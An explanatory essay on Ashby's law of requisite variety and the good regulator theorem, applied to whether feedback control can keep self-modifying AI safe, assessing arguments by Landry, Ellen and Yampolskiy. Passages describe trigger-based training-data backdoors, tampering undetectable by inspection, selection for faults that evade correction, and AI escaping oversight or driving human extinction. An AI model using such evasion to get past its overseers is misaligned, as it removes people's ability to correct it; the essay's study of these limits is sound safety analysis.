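# Limits of feedback control over self-modifying AI: requisite variety, the good regulator theorem and error correction

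## Regulators, feedback and self-modification

Feedback control means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. Thermostats, autopilots and the reflexes that hold body temperature steady all work this way. The part that makes the corrections, called the regulator or controller, acts to keep chosen outcomes within limits despite disturbances. Engineers usually build a regulator once and then leave it alone. An AI that changes its own code, memory or weights is harder to control, because its regulator may be part of what changes. Some writers argue that such a regulator could never keep the AI's effects within safe limits, citing two theorems from cybernetics, the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem. Whether those theorems settle the question depends on what each one assumes and on how well error correction has worked elsewhere.

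Cybernetics took shape in the 1940s. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, traces it to Norbert Wiener, who suggested the name and wanted one theory of control and communication for machines and living organisms, and to ten conferences that the Macy Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, worked outside that American circle. He directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester and built the homeostat, a machine that adapted towards self-regulation. In the preface to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that he wanted the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism of great complexity. His method was far more general than this medical aim. He compared cybernetics to geometry because it covers all possible machines, including those that nobody has built, just as geometry covers shapes that nobody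 has ever found in nature. This generality allows people to apply his results to AI, but it also means they can't draw conclusions about a particular machine until they specify its disturbances, its possible responses and the outcomes these produce together.

### A heated room

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) introduces most of the vocabulary through the example of keeping the temperature in an office building within 2 °C of 20 °C. The outcome is the indoor temperature, and the goal set is the range of acceptable outcomes, 18 to 22 °C. The regulator is the thermostat and the heater it switches. The 20 °C on the dial is the reference, the stored standard against which a controller compares what it detects. Left alone, the building drifts towards the outdoor temperature. A disturbance is anything that would push the outcome away from its target if the regulator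 did nothing, such as a cold night, an open door or a patch of sunlight.

Ashby adds the environment, which here means the walls, the air and everything else the regulator has to take as given. A round of regulation then has four steps: a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, the environment turns the disturbance and the response into an outcome, and the outcome falls inside or outside the goal set. A good regulator's responses keep the outcome inside the goal set for every disturbance in the range, so a thermostat that works on one mild afternoon may not be a good regulator.

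A regulator can fail because it lacks information or the means to act. Ashby's examples are a railway signalman in fog, who cannot tell where his trains are, and a ship's rudder that has stuck. Chin and colleagues describe an office heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that takes one reading a year, which might be useless even with ample power.

The boundary between the disturbance and the environment is partly a matter of convention. If fluctuations in the mains voltage make a machine erratic, Ashby recommends counting them as part of the disturbance and looking for a regulator that can handle the larger set. He warns that this does not remove the problem, since the new regulator will have to be more complex than the old one. An AI's changes to itself can be counted as part of the disturbance in the same way.

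### Acting on the error or on its cause

An error-controlled regulator responds only after the outcome has begun to deviate, as an ordinary thermostat turns on the heater only after the room has begun to cool. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself and acts before the outcome deviates. For example, a heater connected to a thermometer on the outside wall can start when the weather turns cold, before the room cools.

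Animals regulate their temperature both by responding to disturbances before an error appears and by correcting errors afterwards. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain. When ice-cold air hits the cow, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold and the body has begun to compensate. A centre in the brain also responds to a drop in blood temperature, but it acts mainly as a reserve. Conant and Ashby call this second method, error control, primitive and inferior.

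An error-controlled regulator receives its information through the outcome, so the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it receives. If it succeeded perfectly, it would receive none. Ashby still saw a use for feedback, because many outcomes lie on a scale, and small errors then provide the information that prevents large ones. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and can drink at any of them. Similarly, the office is still comfortable at 19.5 °C. Feedback is much weaker when the outcome doesn't lie on such a scale. If an outcome looks normal until it becomes irreversible, an error-controlled regulator gets no information in time to prevent it.

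To use cause control, someone has to know which causes matter, place a sensor where it will detect them, and make the response fast enough to arrive before the damage. A designer can use both cause control and error control on an AI that edits itself. Cause control would mean examining a proposed change before it takes effect, and error control would mean making the change, watching the results and undoing it if they are bad.

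### Variety and entropy

The basic quantity in the theorems is variety, the number of distinct states something can take. Ashby often expresses it in bits, as a logarithm to base 2. A room that can settle at any of eight temperatures has a variety of 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits, and something with only one possible state has 0 bits. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. He has 3 bits and she has 1, so together they have 4 bits and can sort the chicks into 16 classes. Similarly, ten independent on-off settings in a program give 10 bits, or 1,024 configurations.

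Variety also depends on the observer. Two semaphore arms with eight positions each make 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36. Anyone who argues from the number of an AI's possible effects therefore has to say which differences between effects count. Two emails that differ by a comma are distinct states, but for most purposes a regulator doesn't need to distinguish them.

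Entropy refines the count by taking account of how likely each state is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined it for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

When eight temperatures are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, the same as the variety. When one temperature is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. If the room spends 90% of its time at one temperature and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, the variety is still 3 bits but the entropy is only about 0.75 bits, so entropy reflects the fact that the heating mostly works.

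Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. In principle, cause-controlled regulation can reduce this entropy to 0 bits, but error-controlled regulation cannot. Outcomes with low entropy can still be bad. The temperature of a room stuck at 5 °C has an entropy of 0 bits, while that of a comfortable room that spends equal time at each of four temperatures between 18 and 22 °C has an entropy of 2 bits. Conant and Ashby list membership of a goal set as a separate criterion, and the difference matters when someone uses a theorem about entropy to support a claim about safety.

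### How an AI can change itself

Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own code, weights, memory, tools or hardware. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. Most current AI agents also have a layer of ordinary software around the weights, called scaffolding or a harness. It consists of the standing instructions (the prompt), a store of notes, a set of tools and the code that connects them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes static agents from self-evolving ones by which of these internal states the agent can alter on its own in response to experience and feedback, so an agent with a memory and tools can still be static.

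Changes to memory and prompts are the lightest kind of self-modification. The Dynamic Cheatsheet system keeps a curated store of strategies and code snippets. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes it as answering each query with the memory built from earlier queries, then updating that memory. *ReCreate* (2026) describes other methods that decide what to store, revise or discard from one episode to the next. GEPA and PromptBreeder go further and rewrite the agent's standing instructions based on trial runs.

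Agents can also alter their tools and scaffolding code. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes ToolMaker, which converts whole public code repositories into tools that an agent can call. EvoSOP assembles procedures from past runs into larger tools, then merges, evaluates and prunes them. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent's own code. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) groups it with the prompt-rewriting methods because they all keep the weights frozen and store what the agent has learned in the harness.

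A separate branch of methods changes the model's weights. TTRL uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, while the model is in use rather than beforehand. Tool-R0 uses self-play to train one program that invents tasks and another that solves them, starting from no data. A regulator, whether a person or a program, can read a prompt rewritten by a harness method line by line, but has to infer what a change spread across a network's weights did, largely from behaviour.

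All of these exist as research systems. The papers show that the methods run, but they are weak evidence of how many commercial products modify themselves, or how extensively. People also sometimes control part of the self-modification process. In the early prompt-search methods that *ReCreate* describes, the program generates candidate prompts and keeps those that score best on a validation set, so the people who choose that set choose the reference.

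Two further kinds of self-modification remain hypothetical. In one, an AI designs and trains its own successor with no human involvement, though AI models already write code at the laboratories that train their successors. In the other, an AI redesigns the hardware it runs on and has the new version built. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* lists four things that evolve: the model, its context, its tools and its architecture, where "architecture" means the arrangement of agents and software, not chips.

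The vocabulary of the heated room carries over to an agent that edits its own tools and checks each edit with tests that it runs itself:

| Term | Heated room | Self-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Cold night, open door | Faulty edit, unfamiliar task |
| Regulator | Thermostat and heater | The agent's own routine for testing and undoing edits |
| Outcome | Indoor temperature | Effects of the agent's actions |
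| Goal set | 18 to 22 °C | Effects that people accept |
| Reference | Setting on the dial | Stored tests and rules |

The analogy fits well except at one point. An open door cools the office, but it does not turn the dial, bend the thermometer or rewire the heater. A faulty edit might do the equivalent of any of these if the agent has permission to change its own tests. Designers decide whether to grant that permission.

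### Inside control, outside control and good goals

Discussions of "controlling AI" tend to conflate three questions with different answers. The first is whether people can control the AI from outside by watching it, restricting it, correcting it or switching it off, with or without the help of separate machines. The second is whether the AI can control itself through an internal controller, a regulator that is part of the system it regulates. The third is whether the AI's goals are good.

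In the office, a thermostat set to 35 °C may regulate the temperature flawlessly and still make the building unbearable, so good control does not imply a good goal. A thermostat set to 20 °C with a broken sensor has the right goal but no control. In either case, a caretaker with access to the boiler switch can still control the heating from outside. The thermostat may also work well when the caretaker has lost the key to the boiler room and cannot step in. Ashby left the choice of goal out of his theory. He assumed throughout that outside considerations had already fixed which outcomes were acceptable, and asked only how to achieve them. His results therefore cannot show whether an AI's goals will be good or bad, but they do bear on whether a regulator can hold an outcome to a goal that someone has chosen.

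Chin and colleagues make the same separation in a wider setting. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that pursues it. The two are separate for a thermostat. They overlap in a delivery company, since the drivers who carry out its plan also have their own aims, and the company steers them largely through constraints and incentives. Chin and colleagues therefore treat the alignment of goals within a system as a separate requirement from a working feedback loop with enough capacity. They also allow that a system's control loop can sense and adjust the system's own parts as it would the outside world. An internal controller in a self-modifying AI is a loop of this kind.

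They also distinguish losing control of an AI from losing control of the things people care about. Most definitions in the literature concern the AI itself, which escapes oversight or does things people can no longer constrain. But a court that has to sort through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its own work, even if no AI has escaped anyone's control or gained any for itself. A regulator that keeps an AI's code and behaviour exactly to specification could still miss this harm, because it arises in the court. The impossibility argument is likewise about the AI's effects on the world, and about what a controller inside the AI could do to track and correct them.

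## The argument that no internal controller can track every effect

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer, developed the argument that an AI could never control its own effects on the world well enough to keep people safe. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, made it more accessible in the essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* and credits Landry with all the technical reasoning. Will Petillo then restated it as a chain of premises in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit for accuracy. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true and tries only to show that it is plausible, though he reports that some of the researchers exploring it think they can prove it.

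Ellen and Landry's argument is about general AI, which Ellen defines as self-sufficient learning machinery. This means connected artificial components that learn across many domains and can operate, maintain and replace their own parts without people. Such an AI modifies itself both by learning new code and by building new hardware. A company that had automated its whole chain of production would qualify. Today's self-editing agents don't, because people still build and power the machines they run on. To be safe, the AI only has to have effects that leave the world within the range of conditions that humans need to survive. But it has to stay safe over the long term, which *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions for this line of research, takes to mean hundreds of years in practice and perpetuity in theory.

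Landry argues that neither outside nor inside control could work. His case against outside control is a separate argument about energy and economic exchange, which *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarises for lay readers. In the excerpts from his notes in *How ‘Human-Human’ dynamics give way to ‘Human-AI’ and then ‘AI-AI’ dynamics*, he writes that a system of inside control cannot simulate, detect or correct what it would need to. Ellen's essay explains why he thinks so.

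### Five steps of control

Ellen holds that an AI can stay aligned with a goal only through a control loop, because noise and unforeseen interactions keep pushing its effects away from that goal. In this loop, the controller detects inputs through its sensors, models the environment, simulates how effects will spread through the modelled environment, compares those effects with its reference values, and corrects them through its actuators, the parts that act on the world. A thermostat detects, compares and corrects, but it doesn't model or simulate anything. Ellen's controller tries to anticipate effects as well as react to them, so his argument cannot rely on the weakness of pure error control.

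He claims that every step in tracking an AI's effects has a limit. Suppose that an AI runs a region's water supply and has just rewritten its own scheduling code. Its sensors sit in particular places, while its effects spread along rivers and through the economy. Noise weakens signals over distance, every instrument has a smallest difference it can register, and the AI loses detail when it compresses readings to store them. A chlorine sensor also won't detect a contaminant that nobody thought to measure.

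Ellen asks to what extent the machinery's interactions with society and ecosystems are too complex for the machinery to model by itself. He names the law of requisite variety in brackets but derives nothing from it. The law is Ashby's result that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows. Because it limits responses rather than models, Ellen still has to show that an incomplete model of these interactions leaves the AI with too few useful responses. He also asks whether an AI can model code that it will learn only later, from inputs it has not yet received.

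Simulation raises different difficulties. Some computations have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. The simulation also has to run faster than the real effects spread, or the warning will arrive after the damage.

To compare effects with its reference values, the AI has to put unlike things, such as cheaper water for farms and a lower river for fish, on a common scale. Ellen likens this to the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case exactly and quickly, though they often find good approximate answers. He adds that people hold conflicting moral assumptions, and that someone has to choose between them before the AI has any reference values. This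 last difficulty is about choosing the AI's goal rather than about control.

Correction is delayed because processing a measurement takes time, and local actuators may not reach effects that have already spread. For example, closing a valve does not recover the water that has already flowed through it. The AI's corrections also change the environment, which changes its inputs and therefore what it learns. Ellen doubts that the AI could keep this feedback loop under control.

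Ellen presents these limits as fifteen questions for academics, several of which begin with "to what extent", and he leaves out formal reasoning to keep the essay short. Landry is more categorical. In a March 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he names five similar requirements: knowing a system's inputs, modelling its interior, predicting its outputs, comparing them with a standard and constraining its behaviour. He argues that failing any one of them would defeat safety, and that all of them fail, some for physical reasons and some for mathematical ones. His mathematical example is Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour. But he says of each requirement that nobody can *always* or completely meet it, and a controller could fall short of that standard and still catch every effect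 that matters.

### Whether the shortfalls multiply

Ellen claims that the effects missed at each step compound multiplicatively over the five steps. He gives no figures, but if each step handled 99% of effects and the steps failed independently, the whole loop would handle about 95% (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). At 90% per step, it would handle only 59%. This calculation depends on independence, because if all five steps missed the same 10% of effects, the loop would still handle 90%.

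The calculation also covers only one pass. A controller that checks again may correct effects it missed, provided they are still visible and reversible. The percentages also treat all effects alike. The missing 5% might consist of effects nobody would notice, or it might include one that poisons a city. Multiplying the shortfalls therefore gives a reason to expect incomplete control, but it can't show how dangerous the uncontrolled effects are.

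### Monitoring, layers and delay

Ellen gives three more specific reasons for expecting an internal controller to fall behind. They appear in his comment replying to Tamsin Leake, who had argued that an aligned AI could protect itself with error-correcting codes.

Ellen describes what he calls the inequality of monitoring. He argues that an AI needs a collection of other circuits to work out even roughly what a single neural-network circuit does to its surroundings. Each of those circuits has side effects of its own, so the AI needs a larger collection to monitor them, and so on without end. Ellen concludes that no system can detect and correct all the side effects of all its own parts.

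The regress is valid if monitoring something always takes more resources than the thing itself. That is plausible for tracking all of a circuit's microscopic effects, down to the heat and stray electrical fields, but false for many coarser properties. A thermostat tracks the air temperature in an office with one sensor, although the office contains vastly more molecules than the thermostat has parts. Ellen answers that a small effect can grow into a large one if it feeds into a chaotic system or a self-reinforcing cycle, and that nobody can rule this out in advance. So the disagreement is about how many microscopic effects grow in this way, and whether they can be detected in time to act.

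Ellen also doesn't think a more capable AI would do better. He says the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially as components are added. The exponential figure comes from counting groups of every size. Ten components form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty form over a million. The number of pairs grows much more slowly, from 45 to 190. Whether an AI has to track every group depends on its design, because engineers often divide systems into modules so that most parts don't affect one another.

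His next reason is that errors become harder to define at higher layers of a system. At the lowest layer, a stray electromagnetic pulse flips a bit, and the machine can find the fault by comparing redundant copies. When data packets are distorted on a network, checksums (short numbers computed from the data) reveal the change. One layer up, an application runs a program that contains a Trojan horse. Every bit of the program may be exactly as its author intended, so engineers can't detect the Trojan horse with copies or checksums and use virus signatures instead. In a neural network, an attacker can plant examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a chosen trigger. Ellen also describes tampering that would make it computationally infeasible, even for an inspector who could see all of the model's internals, to find a single input on which the altered model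 behaves differently.

These examples support Ellen's warning that success at one layer is little evidence of success at the next, since a plan can be copied perfectly and still be bad. They are weaker evidence that correction at the top layer is impossible. The planted trigger requires an adversary with access to the training data or the model's starting weights. The undetectable version shows that one kind of inspection can fail, but other defences, such as controlling who supplies the data, work differently. Ellen's point about definitions applies more widely, because engineers checking for a "harmful effect on people" have no equivalent of the correct bit to compare against.

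Delay is the last of the three. An AI takes many processor cycles to inspect a new piece of its own code, measure its effects and compare them with the reference values. By then, the code may have set off effects that the controller can no longer reach. The AI could hold new code back until the inspection is over, but Ellen replies that it could not pause everything, since the inspector is itself part of the AI. If it paused only the changed code, something would have to keep confirming, accurately and for millennia, that the rest was unchanged. The inspector also has to run new code in realistic conditions to learn its full effects, and it needs upgrades of its own as the code becomes more complex.

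Some lag between a change and its correction is unavoidable. Whether it is fatal depends on how quickly the damage grows. A water authority that tests its supply once a day can cope with a slow rise in nitrates but not with a sudden release of cyanide. Ellen shows that many computations happen before the correction arrives by comparing the lag with the processor's clock, but he doesn't compare it with the time those computations take to do irreversible harm.

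He adds a claim about selection that makes the other three more serious. A correction method removes the faulty variants it can detect and leaves the rest, so over many rounds the survivors are increasingly those that escape detection. He gives the example of viruses, which selection keeps small because smaller ones get past the immune system more often. If this is right, a controller may look more successful as the remaining faults become harder to detect. The process requires variants that copy themselves and whose harmful effects help them spread, or at least don't hinder them, so it doesn't apply to a one-off coding mistake that nothing copies.

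### How much control would be enough

Ellen recognises that incomplete control can be adequate. He writes that every method of control is incomplete, and that the question is whether the control possible exceeds the control necessary. Petillo's fifth premise is that it does not, because an AI powerful enough to shape world events needs more control to preserve its values than any system could have. He calls this a difference in kind and says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. Commenters on the post identified this premise as the main point of dispute.

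Petillo instead offers an intuition about prediction. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure in a container. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in the model grow exponentially, and the predicted paths drift away from the real ones. Petillo suggests asking which of these the world resembles. Most people would probably say both, depending on the outcome. A country's electricity demand tomorrow is fairly predictable, but the fortunes of one new company over ten years are not. The comparison also leaves out correction, since a controller that keeps taking measurements doesn't need to predict the whole path in advance.

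Landry and Ellen also argue that such an AI would eventually kill everyone, through a process they call substrate-needs convergence. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen describes general AI as a changing population of parts, in which the parts whose effects help them persist and multiply become more common, whatever the AI's explicit goals. Making those parts requires conditions deadly to people, such as the temperatures above 1,400 °C at which chip makers melt their raw material, so he expects the machinery to remake the planet in ways that meet those conditions. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would destroy the world's ecosystems in under 500 years, and *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only safe course is not to build general AI. Someone could accept that an internal controller misses some effects and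 still reject this argument, because it also requires that the machinery be self-sufficient, that selection overpower deliberate design, and that the needs of machines and people conflict everywhere people live. Mitchell Porter disputed the last premise, arguing that machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with.

### Yampolskiy's use of the two theorems

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) also cites both cybernetic theorems in *On Controllability of AI*. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. His regulator is therefore a group of people controlling the AI, whereas Landry and Ellen's is inside the AI and has to regulate the AI's effects on the world.

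Yampolskiy uses the good regulator theorem to argue that people can't control a superintelligent system. He quotes Conant and Ashby's statement that a regulator which is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. From this he concludes that people would have to model a superintelligent system to control it, and he holds that they can't model it. The quoted statement is about the simplest of the most successful regulators, but he applies it to control in general, including control that is only good enough.

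In his argument from requisite variety, he treats the AI as the regulator. He argues that it would face nearly infinite possibilities in the real world, so it would have to create new knowledge to have enough responses to keep people safe. But any limit on what such a creative system produces would, in his view, also remove the variety that safety requires. This dilemma is real for designers who hope to make an AI safe by listing everything it may do. However, the argument assumes that every restriction removes responses that safety needs. A heater that cannot exceed 30 °C has less variety than one without a limit, but it can still keep an office at 20 °C.

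Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's remark that an error-controlled regulator can never be 100% efficient. The remark fits his thesis that complete control is impossible without giving up some safety. His own central proof is a paradox. If someone orders a fully obedient AI to disobey, it breaks the order whatever it does. He presents the theorems from other fields as additional evidence, admits that quoting them briefly forces him to "cherry-pick quotes", and urges readers to consult the originals.

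Yampolskiy's formal claim is much weaker than Landry and Ellen's. He allows for partial control, and even for a balance at which an AI is very beneficial and poses only a limited risk. He reaches a pessimistic conclusion by adding that partial safety does not count as safety where human extinction is possible. That is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and neither Ashby nor Conant proved anything about that.

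### The argument in numbered steps

Leaving extinction aside, the case against an internal controller runs as follows.

1. *Definition.* The AI is machinery that learns, maintains itself and replaces its own parts without people. It is safe if its effects leave the world within the conditions that humans need to survive.
2. *Definition, with an empirical claim attached.* Control is a loop that detects, models, simulates, compares and corrects effects. The empirical claim is that nothing else could keep such an AI safe, which Leake denies.
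3. *Theorem.* A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows.
4. *Empirical claim.* The AI's interactions with the world take more distinct forms than its internal controller has responses.
5. *Empirical claim.* Monitoring a component takes more components than it monitors, errors get harder to define at higher layers, and correction lags behind change.
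6. *Inference from steps 2 to 5, if the theorem's assumptions hold.* The controller fails to detect or correct some of the AI's effects. **It does not control all effects.**
7. *Empirical claim.* Feedback and selection make some of the uncorrected effects grow faster than later corrections can shrink them.
8. *Empirical claim.* Staying safe for hundreds of years therefore takes more control than any internal controller can have. **"Not all effects" has now become "not enough effects".**
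9. *Conclusion.* No internal controller can keep the AI safe over the long term.

The argument's steps up to the inference that some effects go uncorrected also apply to an office thermostat. It has two responses, on and off, and no influence over the humidity, the noise or the fading of the carpet. It still keeps the office within its goal set, 18 to 22 °C, because that set restricts only temperature. An AI's goal set is far larger and the stakes are far higher, but leaving some effects uncontrolled doesn't by itself put the outcome outside either goal set. To show that the outcome will fall outside an AI's goal set, the argument needs its claims about growth and selection, which are not part of either cybernetic theorem.

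*Limits to Control* treats a process as beyond sufficient control if some of the states it explores are both unsafe and out of the controller's reach. One such state is enough, however unlikely the AI is to reach it. Ellen's essay has a more useful standard, on which an AI is uncontainable if nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of its causing human extinction stays below some chosen percentage. An AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a lethal state could be beyond sufficient control by the first standard but still containable by the second. To show that an AI is uncontainable, Landry and Ellen would need to establish how often uncorrected effects are dangerous, how quickly they grow and how often a later correction stops them.

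## What the law of requisite variety proves

The law of requisite variety is the only step in the case against an internal controller that is a theorem. Ashby proved it by counting entries in a table that shows the outcome of each combination of disturbance and response. He stressed that the law does not depend on experiment and that no new device could overturn it, just as no discovery could make it possible to arrange three objects in a square. Because the proof does not supply the outcomes for any particular machine, anyone applying the law to one must first find out what they are and fill in the table.

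### Counting rows and columns

Ashby presents regulation as a game. The disturbance fixes a row of the table, the regulator detects which row it is and picks a column, and the outcome stands where the two meet. His first table has three disturbances and three responses:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

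Suppose the goal is outcome a. The regulator can get a every time by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could force b or c just as reliably. In other tables, the desired outcome may be missing from a row, and then no response to that disturbance will produce it.

Little is true of every possible table, so Ashby starts with tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table, a regulator that never changed its response would let every disturbance produce a different outcome. The bound then follows quickly. An outcome that appears at most once in each column appears at most as many times as there are columns, so it can be the result of only that many disturbances. To cover all the rows, the regulator therefore has to let in at least this many outcomes:

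distinct outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses.

Ashby illustrates this with nine disturbances and three responses, where no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator can produce the same outcome for the first three disturbances by using a different response to each, but the fourth then forces a second outcome. Each outcome can cover at most three disturbances, so the nine disturbances lead to at least three outcomes, whatever the regulator does.

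When variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, and the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Ashby thought that the law hardly deserved stating in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He expected the law to be useful for very large systems, where intuition fails. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), he argued that complex systems have varied parts that interact richly, and that much more information therefore flows through them than physicists and chemists usually have to handle. He expected the limit to dominate the choice of strategy for such systems.

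### A clock with three corrections

For example, a clock has one hand and twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. A disturbance moves the hand from 0 to any of the twelve positions, and the regulator can turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 positions. The outcome is the disturbance minus the response, counting round the dial (mod 12). For any fixed response, different disturbances leave the hand in different positions, so no column contains a repeated outcome and the law applies.

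With twelve disturbances and three responses, there must be at least 12/3 = 4 possible outcomes. The regulator can achieve exactly four if it leaves the hand alone after a knock to 0–3, turns it back by 4 after a knock to 4–7, and by 8 after a knock to 8–11. The hand then always ends up at 0, 1, 2 or 3. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of about 3.585 and the responses about 1.585, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

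If all four of those positions are acceptable, regulation is perfect. If only position 0 is acceptable, the same regulator succeeds after knocks to 0, 4 and 8 and fails after the other nine. The law therefore can't show that a regulator will fail until someone specifies the goal set. It then implies that if the number of acceptable outcomes is less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, at least one disturbance will push the outcome outside the goal set.

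Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because the regulator can only move the hand between certain positions:

| Position after the knock | Positions the regulator can reach |
|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 1, 5 or 9 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 6, 10 |
| 3, 7 or 11 | 3, 7, 11 |

A goal set must include at least one position from every row. The set 0, 1, 4 and 8 has four positions but none from the last two rows, so the regulator fails after half of the knocks. The choice of responses matters too. A regulator that could turn the hand back by 0, 1 or 2 would also have three responses, but it couldn't bring the hand into the range 0–3 after a knock to any position from 6 to 11.

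### The entropy form and passive absorption

The count gives a disturbance that happens every minute the same weight as one that happens once a century. Ashby's second proof uses entropy, which accounts for how often each disturbance occurs. H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty left about the response once the disturbance is known. The condition on columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that when the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

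The proof takes two lines. The joint entropy of the disturbance and the response is the same in whichever order one adds it up, and knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

Rearranging the two ends gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracket is how much information the response carries about the disturbance. If the regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the whole of H(R) counts. If the clock's regulator picks its turn by rolling a die, its responses have an entropy of 1.585 bits, but none of it counts and the final position is as uncertain as if the regulator did nothing. Variety in the responses therefore helps only when they depend on the disturbance. The good regulator theorem also concerns how a regulator's responses should depend on the state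 of the system.

Ashby then relaxed the rule against repeats. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by k times the number of responses. The entropy form gains a matching term, K, for the variety that the environment absorbs without any action by the regulator:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 1993) notes that the law has several formulations, which use different measures of variety, and relates one of them to the second law of thermodynamics. One version has an extra term, K, which the paper describes as a constant reduction due to buffering.

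A tortoise's shell is a buffer of this kind. Many different bites and blows have almost no effect on the tissues inside it. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour and must detect and parry each thrust. On the clock, a buffer could be a set of notches at the even positions, so that a hand knocked to an odd position slips back by one. Two knocks now lead to each resting place, so k is 2 and K is 1 bit. The three turns can then bring the hand to 0 or 2 after any knock, which leaves two outcomes instead of four.

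### The link to Shannon's tenth theorem

Ashby regarded Shannon's tenth theorem as a special case of the law. According to the theorem, when a second channel carries corrections for a noisy channel, the amount of noise they can remove is limited by the second channel's capacity. Ashby treated the noise as the disturbance, the correction channel as the regulator, and the message as a constant, because the purpose of regulation is to keep something the same. He concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

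One of his exercises concerns a general facing ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's total variety. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so he can't match every manoeuvre with its own reply. This rules out only complete regulation. A general who just has to hold a bridge can ignore most of what the ten divisions do.

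Shannon's theorem also guarantees that, if the correction channel has enough capacity, a suitable code can remove almost all of the errors in a long message. The law offers no such guarantee, because an engineer can design the code but a regulator has to work with the table it has. As the clock example shows, a regulator with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong kind.

### How small regulators succeed

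The simplest reason a regulator can succeed with fewer responses than there are disturbances is that its goal set is wide, meaning that several outcomes are acceptable. Ashby's example is a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds gin, sherry and whisky, but none of the guests drinks whisky. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two of the butler's three responses are enough for the three possible guests.

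Some disturbances are also rare. Suppose that the clock's hand stays at 0 in 89% of rounds and moves to each of the other eleven positions in 1%. The disturbances still have a variety of 3.585 bits, but their entropy is only about 0.88 bits. Even if 0 is the only acceptable position, the three corrections now succeed 91% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the failures in the other 9% do, and it probably isn't if they are expected to be fatal.

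Regularity in the disturbances helps in a different way. Ashby describes a water bath that faces one of three disturbances each minute: a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 minutes, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no one could build a regulator that stored a separate plan for each sequence. But a machine with one correct response to each of the three disturbances can handle every sequence by reusing the same three rules. Its responses also form 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the law still holds.

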